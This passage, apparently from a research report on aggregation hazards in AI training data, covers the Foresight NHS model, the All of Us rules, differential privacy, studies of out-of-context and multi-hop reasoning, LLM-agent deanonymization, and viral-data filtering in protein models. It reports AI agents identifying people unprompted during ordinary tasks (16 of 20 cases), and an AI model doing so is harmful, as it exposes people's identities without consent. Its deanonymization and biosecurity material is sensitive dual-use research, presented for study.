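NHS England paused the project within a month. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that a joint committee of two doctors' organisations had not known that Foresight was using records that general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) had supplied for Covid-19 research. The committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, but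 said that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data-sharing agreement.

The doctors complained about permission, not a leak. Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, said in RCGP (2025) that GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". A permission problem is harder to fix in a model than in a database, because deleting the GP records would not remove their influence on Foresight's weights. A restriction on one source can therefore raise doubts about whether the whole model may be used.

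Little official information has appeared since. NHS England still described the project as paused in July 2025. That month medConfidential (2025), a medical privacy campaign group, complained to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England from someone who had requested it.

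The most recent account, *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), comes from the same campaigners, medConfidential, who are determined critics of the project. It reports that the researchers published a paper about Foresight in 2026 without any results from the model, because they had not asked staff to check any before the pause. It also says that the researchers have not submitted the project for approval and that the investigation report does not seem to be public. If this account is right, outsiders have no evidence of how well Foresight predicts illness or how much it memorizes.

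### The All of Us rule

The US All of Us programme still keeps models inside its own computing environment, as the National Academies described in 2025. According to the programme's *Policy Questions*, researchers may not export any model trained on individual participants' data, though they may share it with other users of the programme's workspace. They may export a model trained on summary data if no count in the data is below 20. The programme is still discussing where to set the boundary for some kinds of data.

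For genetic data, the restriction comes from the programme's parent agency, NIH. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) covers generative models trained on human genetic data that researchers need permission to use, and it treats a model's weights as a derivative of that data. Researchers can share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they cannot keep it after the project closes. NIH calls this a temporary pause and gives memorization as a reason. The pause is a reasonable precaution given the results of the DNA tests, even though those tests did not use patients' genomes.

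The exception for summary data can still expose individuals, because someone can subtract one count from another, as in the gardening club example. If 46 participants have a certain illness and 45 of them are over 30, both counts are well above 20, but the difference singles out the one participant who is 30 or younger. The programme's advice on sharing code warns against counts that someone could infer, but a researcher has to spot those counts before the advice can help.

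All of Us, an American programme, asks volunteers to join, whereas Foresight used records that already existed for nearly everyone. The All of Us Research Program's *Code of Conduct* (2026) also forbids researchers to link individual participants' data from separate datasets, or with outside data, without permission from a review board, so somebody has to consider the combination before it happens. But the rule covers linking people's records, and a model can learn from two datasets together without matching any person's records, as the bread model did with recipes and flours.

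In December, NIH (2025) proposed a common policy for controlled data. AMIA, a US association for medical informatics, recommended that the policy explicitly cover "linked and derived datasets".

### Training with noise

Keeping a model in a secure workspace limits who can query it. A developer can also limit what the model learns about each patient by training it with differential privacy. The training program caps how much each patient's data can change the weights, adds up the changes from a batch of patients, and adds random noise to the total before updating the weights. The finished model then meets the same kind of mathematical limit as the noisy tables in the previous section.

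The noise makes the model less accurate, usually most of all for rare conditions. Suppose each patient can change a weight by at most 1 and the noise is typically about 10. If 1,000 patients share a pattern, they can change the weight by up to 1,000, so the noise hardly matters. Three patients with a rare illness can change it by at most 3, which is too little to distinguish from the noise.

Pooling can reduce this problem. If 100 hospitals each have three patients with the illness, together they have 300, enough for the pattern to stand out from the same amount of noise. But the cap has to apply to each patient, not each record. Otherwise, someone with ten records in the pool could have ten times the intended influence, and the developer may not know that the records belong to one person.

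Published results show a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. According to the review by Nemecek and colleagues, in models that predict people's traits from their genomes, differential privacy protected against membership inference but made the predictions measurably less accurate. Another team, working with records of genetic mutations, found that it made attacks less successful without stopping them. Large language models that have already had ordinary training can learn quite well under differential privacy, which is encouraging for fine-tuning. But if a developer adds noise only at that stage, it doesn't protect the people in the earlier training data.

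The usual privacy guarantee treats each person's record as separate, but relatives share much of their DNA, so a sister's genome can reveal something about her brother even if the noise hides his own record. Nemecek and colleagues cite research showing that family relationships weaken the protection.

Facts about larger groups get even less protection, as they do in noisy tables. Suppose many people in a former mining village have damaged lungs. A model trained with differential privacy can still learn this and predict lung disease for a resident who refused to take part, and an insurer could use such predictions to charge the whole village more. Differential privacy is meant to let models learn patterns like this one, which a health service could also use to decide to open a lung clinic.

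Preventing the insurer's use requires a rule about permitted purposes. All of Us forbids research that stigmatizes groups, and anyone can ask its review board to examine a project. The board can demand changes or recommend that the programme end the project. It can see what researchers are doing because their work stays in the workspace. Once a model has left the workspace, nobody can check what people ask it about the village.

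## Whether AI models join facts scattered across many sources

The tests on hospital records and DNA looked for information that was in the training data. An aggregation hazard can depend on a conclusion that appears nowhere in those data, so a model could reveal a secret without repeating any record. Researchers have tested whether training produces such conclusions, mostly by teaching language models invented facts.

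Researchers call this ability *out-of-context reasoning*. A model's *context window* is the text available to it when it answers, including the question and anything the model has written so far. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines the ability as reaching a conclusion that requires reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the context window. Suppose a model is trained on one document in which the village baker is named Tom and another in which Tom has won the lottery. If someone asks for the winner's job and the model immediately answers "baker", it is using a conclusion that appears in neither document.

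### A city known only by its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct test of whether a model can infer a fact that many documents together imply but none contains. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". Together, the distances implied where each labelled place was. The team used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances so that they would not match any figures in the model's earlier training data.

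The 25,225 training examples covered five hidden cities, with about 5,000 examples for each. The team then asked the models which city each label stood for, without showing them any distances. City 50337, for example, was Paris. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They also assigned 57% probability to the city's typical food when choosing from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries. The fine-tuning examples never mentioned food, so the models must have connected the inferred location with something they had learned earlier.

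The study had five tasks:

| Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from a hidden city to known ones | The city | Named it 56% of the time |
| Single tosses of a biased coin | How biased it was | Inaccurate, but usually leaned the right way |
| Inputs and outputs of a hidden formula | The formula | Right for most simple formulas, weak on harder ones |
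| Outputs of two unnamed formulas, mixed together | Both formulas | Better than guessing, but poor |
| Whether sums of hidden digits were odd or even | Each digit (0 or 1) | 80% probability on the right digit |

The last task is a larger version of the two-coin secret, because knowing whether several hidden digits add up to an odd or even number reveals nothing about any one digit. A model can therefore learn a fact from examples that are individually useless, at least when it trains on thousands of them in the same format.

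GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues ran on both. Newer models have replaced them, so the older models' failures on complicated formulas are poor evidence about current systems, but their successes still show that models can make this kind of inference. It is harder to say how often this happens in a real pool, because the team's datasets contained little except clues, whereas the clues in a real pool are scattered among millions of unrelated records. The team thought this might make the task harder, but that the greater variety of real data might help.

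### Two facts in separate documents

Many secrets can be worked out by joining a few stated facts, like the three notices about the surprise party. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models join such facts, using invented married couples. Some training examples stated that Russ is married to Hay, and others that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The team worded each fact 30 different ways to help the models learn the fact and not just one sentence. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born, which researchers call a *two-hop* question because answering it takes two steps.

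All four models, including GPT-4o, had learned the separate facts. But they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though the training data included answers to the same question about 450 other couples. They answered well when they could write out the steps first.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns from the first fact to produce Hay's name as an answer, and from the second to respond when the name is in a question. Writing the name down lets the model use it to recall the second fact.

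They also found two situations in which a model could join the facts without writing out its reasoning. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, beat chance when both facts were in the same training document. It also answered about 20% of two-hop questions when it had learned one of the facts, such as who created a real programming language, before fine-tuning.

Both exceptions matter for pooled datasets. A developer who merges each person's records from several agencies into one line, as the university did with the library and the optician, puts the facts in the same document. Because foundation models already contain so much information, a new source may combine more easily with that information than with another new source.

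More recent models are much better at joining facts they already know. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer at once:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
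| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. No model did much better than chance on four steps, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning and used a workaround, which leaves a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high. The facts were also well-known trivia that probably appeared many times in the training data.

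Models need far more training to join longer chains of facts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch on data about invented people with 20 kinds of relationship, such as teacher or instructor. About 20,000 practice questions were enough for two steps. Three steps took 10 times as many, and four steps took 100 times as many, or about two million. With a smaller set of people and relationships, three steps took 5 times as many questions as two steps, and four steps took 20 times as many.

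The number of possible routes explains most of this growth. With 20 relationships, there are 400 two-step routes from each person, 8,000 three-step routes and 160,000 four-step routes. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relationship at each of the first two steps, the models learned four-step questions from the original 20,000. A long chain of reasoning may therefore be much easier to learn if it follows the same route every time. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues tested simpler relations, such as inferring that a < c after training on a < b and b < c. They also found that performance changed with the complexity of the task.

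A model that has to answer immediately can fail to combine facts even when they are all in its prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on about a trillion words and word fragments. He then gave them three people's birth years and told them which of the three was born in the same year as Bob. The best models gave Bob's birth year correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three. Most of that advantage disappeared when he added a few hundred words of unrelated text.

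These limits probably matter most for specialised scientific models. A model that outputs only DNA sequences or tide heights cannot write out its reasoning, and many such models are smaller than Allen-Zhu's. Language models usually do write out their steps, so they only need to store both facts during training and can join them later when someone asks. But training does not always store a fact. Balesni and colleagues repeated each fact 30 times, while the hospital models retained very little about any one patient. Facts about a well-documented site or programme, which many records repeat, may be more exposed than a fact about one person.

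### How an earlier source changes the effect of a later one

A new source may interact with data that another organisation added to the model years earlier. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this with three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of their replies.

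In one experiment, the team showed the model a conversation in which its own replies were in German, then asked its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, up from 49% when it had seen no conversation. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

A second experiment more closely resembles training on pooled datasets. The team trained GPT-4o in rounds on replies that used more and more words beginning with vowels and never mentioned Axolotl. The version that had already learned the descriptions reached 50% vowel words after four rounds, while an ordinary version needed seven. A reviewer who tested the vowel replies only on the ordinary version would have underestimated their effect on the version that had learned the descriptions. The result comes from one model and one odd habit, so it shows that the effect exists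 but not how common it is.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports a larger effect of earlier training. The researchers trained a model on text from which they had removed Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, against 76% for a model trained on everything. When the researchers restored the missing text, the first model closed half the gap after 9.4 million tokens (words or word fragments) of mixed training data. An untrained model needed 450 million tokens to reach the same accuracy. The other sources had evidently supplied most of what the first model needed. A model trained on a pool that lacks one source may therefore pass a test and still need only a short training run to reach the threshold.

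Sometimes harmless training changes a model in ways that nobody can explain. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Terry fine-tuned two copies of a model on about 100 favourite sports teams each, one on teams from coastal US states and the other on teams from the South. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies changed their political answers substantially, but in similar ways and with no clear leaning, and they often gave incoherent reasons. The training may have only taught them to state opinions, or it may have damaged them. A reviewer could not have predicted the result from the lists of teams.

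A model can also draw false conclusions. *Generalization or Hallucination?* attributes both correct and invented inferences to the same tendency to associate concepts, whether or not one concept causes the other. Someone who extracts an apparent secret from a model may therefore need another source to confirm it. This need for confirmation gives real secrets some protection, but it does not protect a person about whom the model has inferred something untrue.

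### Joining facts at the time of use

An AI agent can also search for documents and reason about them when someone asks a question. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) calls this the open-book case, and calls answering from what a model learned in training the closed-book case. An agent's operator can still block access to a source, which a developer can't do after training a model on it, and can log which documents the agent opened. But the agent can also use sources that no developer pooled for training.

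AI agents can now join scattered facts well enough to identify people who write under pseudonyms. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), an agent correctly named 226 of 338 users of an online forum, or 67%, after the team removed direct identifiers from their profiles. It named the wrong person for 25, so 90% of its answers were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. From partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, the agent correctly identified nine and misidentified two, as far as the team could tell from its own checks.

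The team also tested a separate system that took people's profiles on one website and searched for their accounts among about 89,000 on another. When the team limited it to high-confidence matches, 99% of which were right, it found 45.1% of the people. An older statistical technique found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to identify than most because all of them had openly linked their accounts to their real profiles. In a harder test, which matched users across film discussion groups, the system identified only 2.8% at the same level of accuracy. But the risk rose quickly with how much people had written. When the system answered less cautiously, so that 90% of its answers were right, it identified 3.1% of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

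Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a well-known test with film ratings. Each system received a few slightly inaccurate ratings and had to find the person they came from among 1,000 anonymous records:

| Ratings known | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 | Older technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 53% | 56–60% |
| 4 | 95% | 97% | 91–92% |
| 8 | 99% | 97% | 98–99% |

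Only the GPT-5 agents outperformed the older technique, mostly in the sparsest case. With eight ratings, the older technique was already almost perfect. But experts had to design it for the purpose, whereas the agents worked from general instructions in plain English.

Ko and colleagues also gave agents ordinary tasks with invented data that happened to make identification possible. Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases without being asked to. Telling the agents to protect privacy suppressed this behaviour but also made them worse at their assigned tasks.

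Lermen and colleagues think their system mostly uses clues a skilled investigator would notice, and that the main change is the lower cost. The tedium of linking records therefore protects those records much less than it used to, whether or not anyone trains a model on them.

### If agents can join the sources anyway

Keeping the booking page, the cake order and the newsletter out of a training pool won't keep the surprise party secret if an agent can find them anyway. Quist's argument about futility applies here too, but the adversary is now much cheaper to employ.

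The objection is right about a few stated facts in documents the agent can reach. Models join such facts much more reliably when they can write out the steps than when they must answer at once. Training on all three notices would add little to what an agent could already do, so leaving one out would protect very little.

The objection fails for controlled sources such as the veterans' health records. An outside agent can't read those records, but anyone who downloaded a model trained on them could use what it had learned.

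It is also much weaker for statistical patterns that appear only across a large number of records. In the coin task, Treutlein and colleagues calculated that it takes at least 122 tosses to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. Distinguishing 70% from 71% takes nearly 14,000 tosses, because a difference one-tenth the size requires roughly 100 times as much data. Many useful patterns in health or climate data are at least that faint, so reading a handful of records will not reveal them.

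Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them. It did worse than the trained models on all five tasks and essentially failed to infer the cities, the coins' biases or the hidden digits. Going from 10 examples to 200 made little difference. These results are only weak evidence about current agents, because the model was old and could not write out its reasoning or run code.

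An agent that can run code doesn't have to read every record, since a one-line program can count a million coin tosses. The objection therefore still applies to simple patterns in public data, if somebody knows what to count. Training, by contrast, searches for any pattern that reduces the model's error, including patterns nobody has thought of. The agent could train a model itself, but it would then have pooled the data and created whatever hazard that pool carries.

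No published experiment seems to have compared an agent with a trained model on a pattern spread across millions of records, so it is unknown how much better the trained model would do. A developer who argues that agents make the hazard of pooled data irrelevant should at least show that every source is public and that the hazard comes from a few stated facts.

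## What biological training data contributes to dangerous capabilities

Developers of biological AI models have sometimes deliberately left data out of training, then measured what the models could no longer do. These experiments are the closest thing to a direct test of what one source adds to a combined dataset. But the developers excluded data already considered risky, so the experiments are weaker evidence about harmless sources that become dangerous together.

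### What the models learn from

Most biological models learn mainly from sequences. A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. They write DNA the same way, using just four letters. The data need no labels. As *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains, the training program usually removes part of a sequence and the model has to fill in the missing part. The model can do that well only by learning the patterns evolution has left in the sequences.

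A trained model can then rate a mutation that no laboratory has tried. A researcher hides one letter of a protein and compares the probabilities that the model gives to two candidates:

mutation score = log Pr(new letter) − log Pr(original letter)

If the model gives the original letter a 60% chance and the new one 0.6%, the score is −4.6, and the change probably damages the protein. If the new letter gets 30% instead, the score is −0.7, and the protein will probably still work.

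Models can also learn from structures, which record where a protein's atoms sit, and from measurements of function, such as how brightly a protein glows. These data are scarcer because machines can read DNA cheaply, but finding out what a protein does usually takes an experiment. The protein model ESM3 learns from sequences, structures and function together. EvolutionaryScale's announcement, *ESM3*, describes it as the first generative model to do so. The open version was trained on 3.15 billion sequences, 236 million structures and 539 million proteins with notes on their function, according to Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. These totals include computer-generated data.

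### Why a second kind of data can help

Suppose a carpenter measures a shelf with a tape that has stretched, so that it reads 2 mm short. Her readings also vary by about 3 mm because her hand shakes. If she averages *n* readings, her typical error is

√(2² + 3²/*n*) mm

One reading gives an error of about 3.6 mm, nine readings give 2.2 mm, and 900 readings still give 2 mm, because averaging removes the error from the shake but not the error from the stretched tape. Nine readings with an unstretched tape would bring the error down to 1 mm, so a small amount of a different kind of data can reduce error more than a much larger amount of the same kind.

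An amino acid may be common at one position in a group of related proteins because the proteins need it there, or only because the species all inherited it from one ancestor. Another million sequences from the same group might not show which explanation is right. A laboratory can find out in one experiment by changing the amino acid and checking whether the protein still works.

AlphaFold benefited from this kind of combination when it used related sequences along with known structures. Another example involves BRCA1, a gene in which some variants raise the risk of breast cancer and many others have effects that doctors can't yet interpret. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's genome model, was over 90% accurate in tests on BRCA1 variants, according to the institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. Evo 2 learned only from DNA sequences, but Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome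 modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they got the best results then available on BRCA1 variants of unknown significance by training a second model on labelled examples, with what Evo 2 had learned as its input.

That success doesn't show how much each kind of data contributed. Measuring this requires training models with and without each kind, and the most careful published comparison comes from research on excluding viruses from training data.

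### ESM3 and Evo 2

The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 removed viral data before they released models that anyone can download. For ESM3's open version, its developers also removed data on some proteins found in organisms on a US government list of dangerous biological agents.

ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related benchmarks when its training data excluded viral proteins, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which proposes Biosecurity Data Levels. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports more specifically that ESM3 became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while its predictions for other proteins hardly changed. Neither paper quantifies the drop.

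Evo 2's training data left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. Brixi and colleagues compared the model's mutation scores with laboratory measurements. For bacterial and human proteins, the scores were about as good as those of the best comparable protein models. For proteins from viruses that infect people, the scores did not correlate with the measurements. When the researchers prompted the model to complete such a protein, its output was essentially random.

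The difference is large, but it compares two kinds of protein in one model, not two versions of the model. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its training data had included the missing viruses.

It might have done badly anyway. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that even models whose training data included viral proteins struggled with them. The study measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of amino acids a model is choosing between when it predicts a hidden one. A model that guessed evenly among all 20 would score 20.

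| Proteins given to ESMC, a relative of ESM3 | Median perplexity |
|---|---|
| From cells, available before training | 3.2 |
| From cells, released after training | 5.3 |
| From viruses | 15.3 |

The middle row is the most informative because the model filled in those proteins far better than viral ones, even though they were absent from its training data. Viral proteins make up under 1% of the collection behind these models, and evolution shapes them differently, so a model trained mostly on cellular proteins predicts them less well. ESM3's open version was trained without viruses, but its results for viral proteins still fell between those for cellular proteins and scrambled sequences, as they did in related models. Some of the poor performance that people attribute to excluding viral data may therefore come from viral proteins being harder to model.

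Later work found that further training can at least partly undo these exclusions.

### The same model with and without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, ran the comparison missing from the Evo 2 study. They trained ESM-2, an older relative of ESM3, in five sizes. At each size, they trained one version on the full protein collection and others on copies with viral proteins removed. Every version had the same number of training steps.

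They tested how well each version ranked mutations by their effects. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model's ranking exactly matches the ranking from laboratory measurements and 0 if the two are unrelated. They also tested whether the model's internal workings revealed which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

| Model size (adjustable numbers) | Change in mutation ranking for viral proteins | Change in contact prediction for viral proteins |
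|---|---|---|
| 150 million | No significant change | −1.6 percentage points |
| 650 million | −0.068 | −1.7 percentage points |
| 3 billion | −0.124 | −2.8 percentage points |

For other proteins, mutation ranking stayed almost the same, and contact prediction improved slightly in the two largest models. The filter therefore worked as intended. But one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and two others showed almost no drop in mutation ranking.

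Filtering reduced larger models' scores on viral mutations more because those models scored higher without it. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, the two improved by the same amount. Leaving a source out of a small trial model is a way to measure its contribution with less compute, but the trial could find almost no effect even if the source would make a large difference to the full-size model.

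A source's share of the pool is also a poor guide to its importance. In the 650-million model, removing 0.11% of the collection raised the error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Removing 4.8%, over 40 times as much, raised it by 0.161 nats.

In this study, the team trained each version only once, so chance may account for some differences between sizes, and they used only one type of model. The tests measure predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and Maiwald and colleagues say no benchmark yet exists for converting such predictions into a measure of that ability.

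### Why removing one source cannot reveal an interaction

Suppose the bakers who tested the bread model had removed only the flour table. The number of good loaves would have fallen from 70 to 20, and they might have attributed all 50 lost loaves to the table alone, although 45 of them came from its interaction with the recipes. A before-and-after comparison measures a source's own effect and its interactions together. Separating them takes four models, trained on both sources, on each source alone, and on neither.

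The exclusion experiments trained no model on viral data alone, so their main results can't show whether viral data interact with the rest of the training data. The developers removed the viral data because the data seemed risky, so the experiments show even less about whether two sources that everyone considers harmless interact.

A further experiment by Maiwald and colleagues comes closer. They trained their largest models further on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter had permitted, and then tested the models on viral proteins. The paper gives two of the scores below directly, and the other two are calculated from the gaps it reports. All four models were also trained on ordinary protein sequences.

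| Added training data | Mutation ranking score for viral proteins |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.141 |
| Measurements of non-viral proteins | 0.214 |
| Viral sequences | about 0.257 |
| Both | 0.305 |

The model did best with both kinds of data. But the interaction is 0.305 − 0.214 − 0.257 + 0.141 = −0.025, so the two together helped slightly less than the sum of their separate gains, probably because they overlap. Since each model had only one original training run, a difference this small could be chance, but the results show no sign of the large positive interaction in the bread example. Adding more sequences helped more than adding a second kind of data, presumably because the added sequences came from the group of proteins used in the test.

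With the permitted measurements, the model still recovered 63% of the performance it had lost to the filter. On 16 further tests, with proteins unrelated to those in the measurements, it recovered only 33%. A model can therefore generalize from permitted data to an excluded subject, but it seems to gain less the further the subject is from that data.

The pattern was the same when the team removed only some families of viruses. The loss stayed mostly within those families, which suggests that the model had not learned much about one family from the others. In the experiment on Rust, by contrast, the model learned most of what it needed from the rest of the training text. Programming languages borrow heavily from one another, and many textbooks compare them, so gaps in text data may be easier to fill from what remains.

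The pair could still be an aggregation hazard. With a threshold of 0.30, either addition would pass alone, but the two together would fail.

One result does leave room for a positive interaction. The virus family on which performance fell most after filtering also has proteins with close relatives in ordinary cells, and Bigot and colleagues suggest that these relatives help larger models handle the family. If the relatives were enough by themselves, removing the viral proteins should have done little damage. The model may need both, or it may have learned this family best and so had the most performance to lose, which would fit a pattern that Maiwald and colleagues found across families. Training a model only on viral proteins would help decide between these explanations, but neither team did this.

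### Filtering the text that language models read

Language models learn biology from papers, textbooks and web pages, so developers can filter those too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a multi-stage filter to remove text about dual-use biology from language models' training data. The filtered models scored low on proxy tests for dangerous biological knowledge, and their general abilities were unaffected. They also withstood attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million words and word fragments.

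Maiwald and colleagues describe two 2026 studies by other teams of language models trained on filtered data, one with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and the other up to 5 billion. In both, larger models lost more ability in the subject that was filtered out, as the protein models did.

These results are some evidence that harmless documents in ordinary text do not combine to give a model dangerous knowledge. A filter of this kind judges each document separately, so it would let through documents that are dangerous only in combination. If the remaining documents had together implied what the filter removed, the models could have worked it out and should have scored higher. But the information may have been there, and the models may have been too weak to combine it. The main model in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and newer models are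 much better at joining facts from separate documents.

The tests also measured what the models had learned in training, without outside information. A language model trained on filtered data can still use a document it is given, so filtering protects less when the model works as an agent with a search engine. Protein models that look up related sequences may have the same weakness, but Maiwald and colleagues did not test any.

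### A shortage of measurements

In 2025, the National Academies concluded that nobody could use the AI tools of the time to design and build a new infectious agent capable of causing an epidemic, because scientists understood too little about the biology and there was too little good data.

The missing data were mainly data linking sequences to complex traits. A protein's shape is a fairly simple trait, because it depends largely on one sequence and a laboratory can measure it directly. AlphaFold could learn from the known shapes of roughly 200,000 proteins. But a tomato's sweetness depends on many genes, as well as soil and weather, and a breeder with the complete DNA of a million tomatoes can't learn what makes them sweet if nobody has measured their sweetness. The National Academies found a similar gap for viruses, with millions of sequences in public archives but measurements for only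 a small fraction of them.

Since a model needs data before it can learn, the National Academies proposed treating new datasets as a "leading indicator" of new abilities. They recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials decide in advance that if researchers collect a certain dataset, evaluators will start testing for a certain ability. This avoids restrictions until there is reason for concern. However, someone has to think of a combination of datasets before officials can plan for it, so the strategy would miss a hazard that nobody expects from two ordinary datasets.

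The same report urges agencies to end the shortage by creating large new datasets and combining small, scattered ones. There are good reasons to do this, because the data that would help someone design a harmful organism overlap with the data that would help others design vaccines. But if a lack of data is what prevents a dangerous capability, a successful pooling programme would remove that protection along with the obstacle to research. The if-then strategy would then have to work well and quickly.

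It also depends on officials knowing which datasets exist. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on Evo 2, warns that companies and governments may hold data that outsiders cannot see, so outsiders would be unsure what a model trained on those data could do.

### What has changed since 2025

The National Academies' main conclusion still holds, at least in published research. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) found no study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

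The National Academies also said that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. Later work has weakened this narrower claim. Researchers used the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and laboratory tests found 16 that worked. This was easier than starting from nothing because the designs built on a known virus, and Chan and colleagues cite later research finding that viable designs stay close to known sequences. Still, the models learned from sequences, without the measurements of complex traits that the National Academies thought a more ambitious design would require.

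Bloomfield and colleagues' tiers assume that a model needs data about a trait to become good at predicting it, and they say they would have to revise the scheme if models could generalize well enough from large amounts of sequence data alone. The exclusion experiments mostly support this assumption, since models trained without viral proteins stayed worse at predicting them. But the unfiltered protein models in Maiwald and colleagues' study became much better at ranking viral mutations as they grew, although every size was trained on the same data. This counts against relying on new datasets as the only warning.

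General-purpose language models have shown stronger results on computer-based biology tasks than in helping people do laboratory work. In a 2026 study that Chan and colleagues describe, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems, the leading model scored 43.8%, while experts scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. But in a randomized trial with 153 participants, language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory work, though novices who used them made modestly more progress on some steps.

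The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not apply to the much stronger ones available now. Some researchers also think such trials understate the risk because hands-on experience matters less than people assume. But scoring well on written questions is very different from completing an experiment, where a person may have to notice a problem before they can ask about it.

Language models can now also operate specialised biological tools. According to Chan and colleagues, Claude, without step-by-step human direction, has designed new proteins that attach to chosen targets, and laboratory experiments confirmed that they worked. An agent like this can use one model trained on scientific text and another trained on protein sequences, even if no developer has trained a single model on both. Reviewing either model's training data would not reveal what the agent can do with the two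 together.

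## Energy data, and pools that cross fields

The main worry with energy data is that someone might find out where a system is weak, whereas with biological data it is that a model might learn to do something dangerous. Nuclear subjects also raise concerns about design knowledge, which the US government has tried to keep secret since the 1940s.

A weakness often belongs to a whole network rather than to any one part. Suppose an office has six coffee machines. The caretaker has a list of which socket each machine uses, and the electrician has a list of which fuse protects each socket. Neither list reveals a weakness on its own, but together they show that five of the six machines depend on one fuse, which possibly nobody in the office knew.

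This makes testing harder than for most disclosures, because examiners won't know to test for a weakness that the owner has never noticed. But the harm is easier to repair. The office can move some machines to another fuse, and then it hardly matters who has read the lists, whereas a patient can't change her genome. Secrecy can even hinder repair if it stops the owner, or a helpful outsider, from finding the weakness first.

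### What the energy rules protect

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity and gas that cross US state lines. After the attacks of September 2001, it created a protected category called *critical energy infrastructure information*, and FERC (2003) set up a procedure for requesting access to it. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the category covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information. The information must include details about producing, moving or distributing energy, be potentially useful to someone planning an attack, be exempt from mandatory release under the Freedom of Information Act, and do more than give a facility's general location.

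Individually public facts mostly fall outside this definition. An agency can hardly claim that a fact on its own website is exempt from release, and the rule deliberately excludes general locations. Unlike the order on classified information, the definition has no clause about collections. But it doesn't exclude them, since an engineer could assemble public facts into a study that contains vulnerability information. Under another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, a coordinator at FERC decides whether particular information fits the definition.

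FERC (2016) revised its procedures to carry out a 2015 law that protects information about the main electricity system. The law covers information that federal agencies produce or receive, so it would normally not cover a model that a company trains on public maps for its own use.

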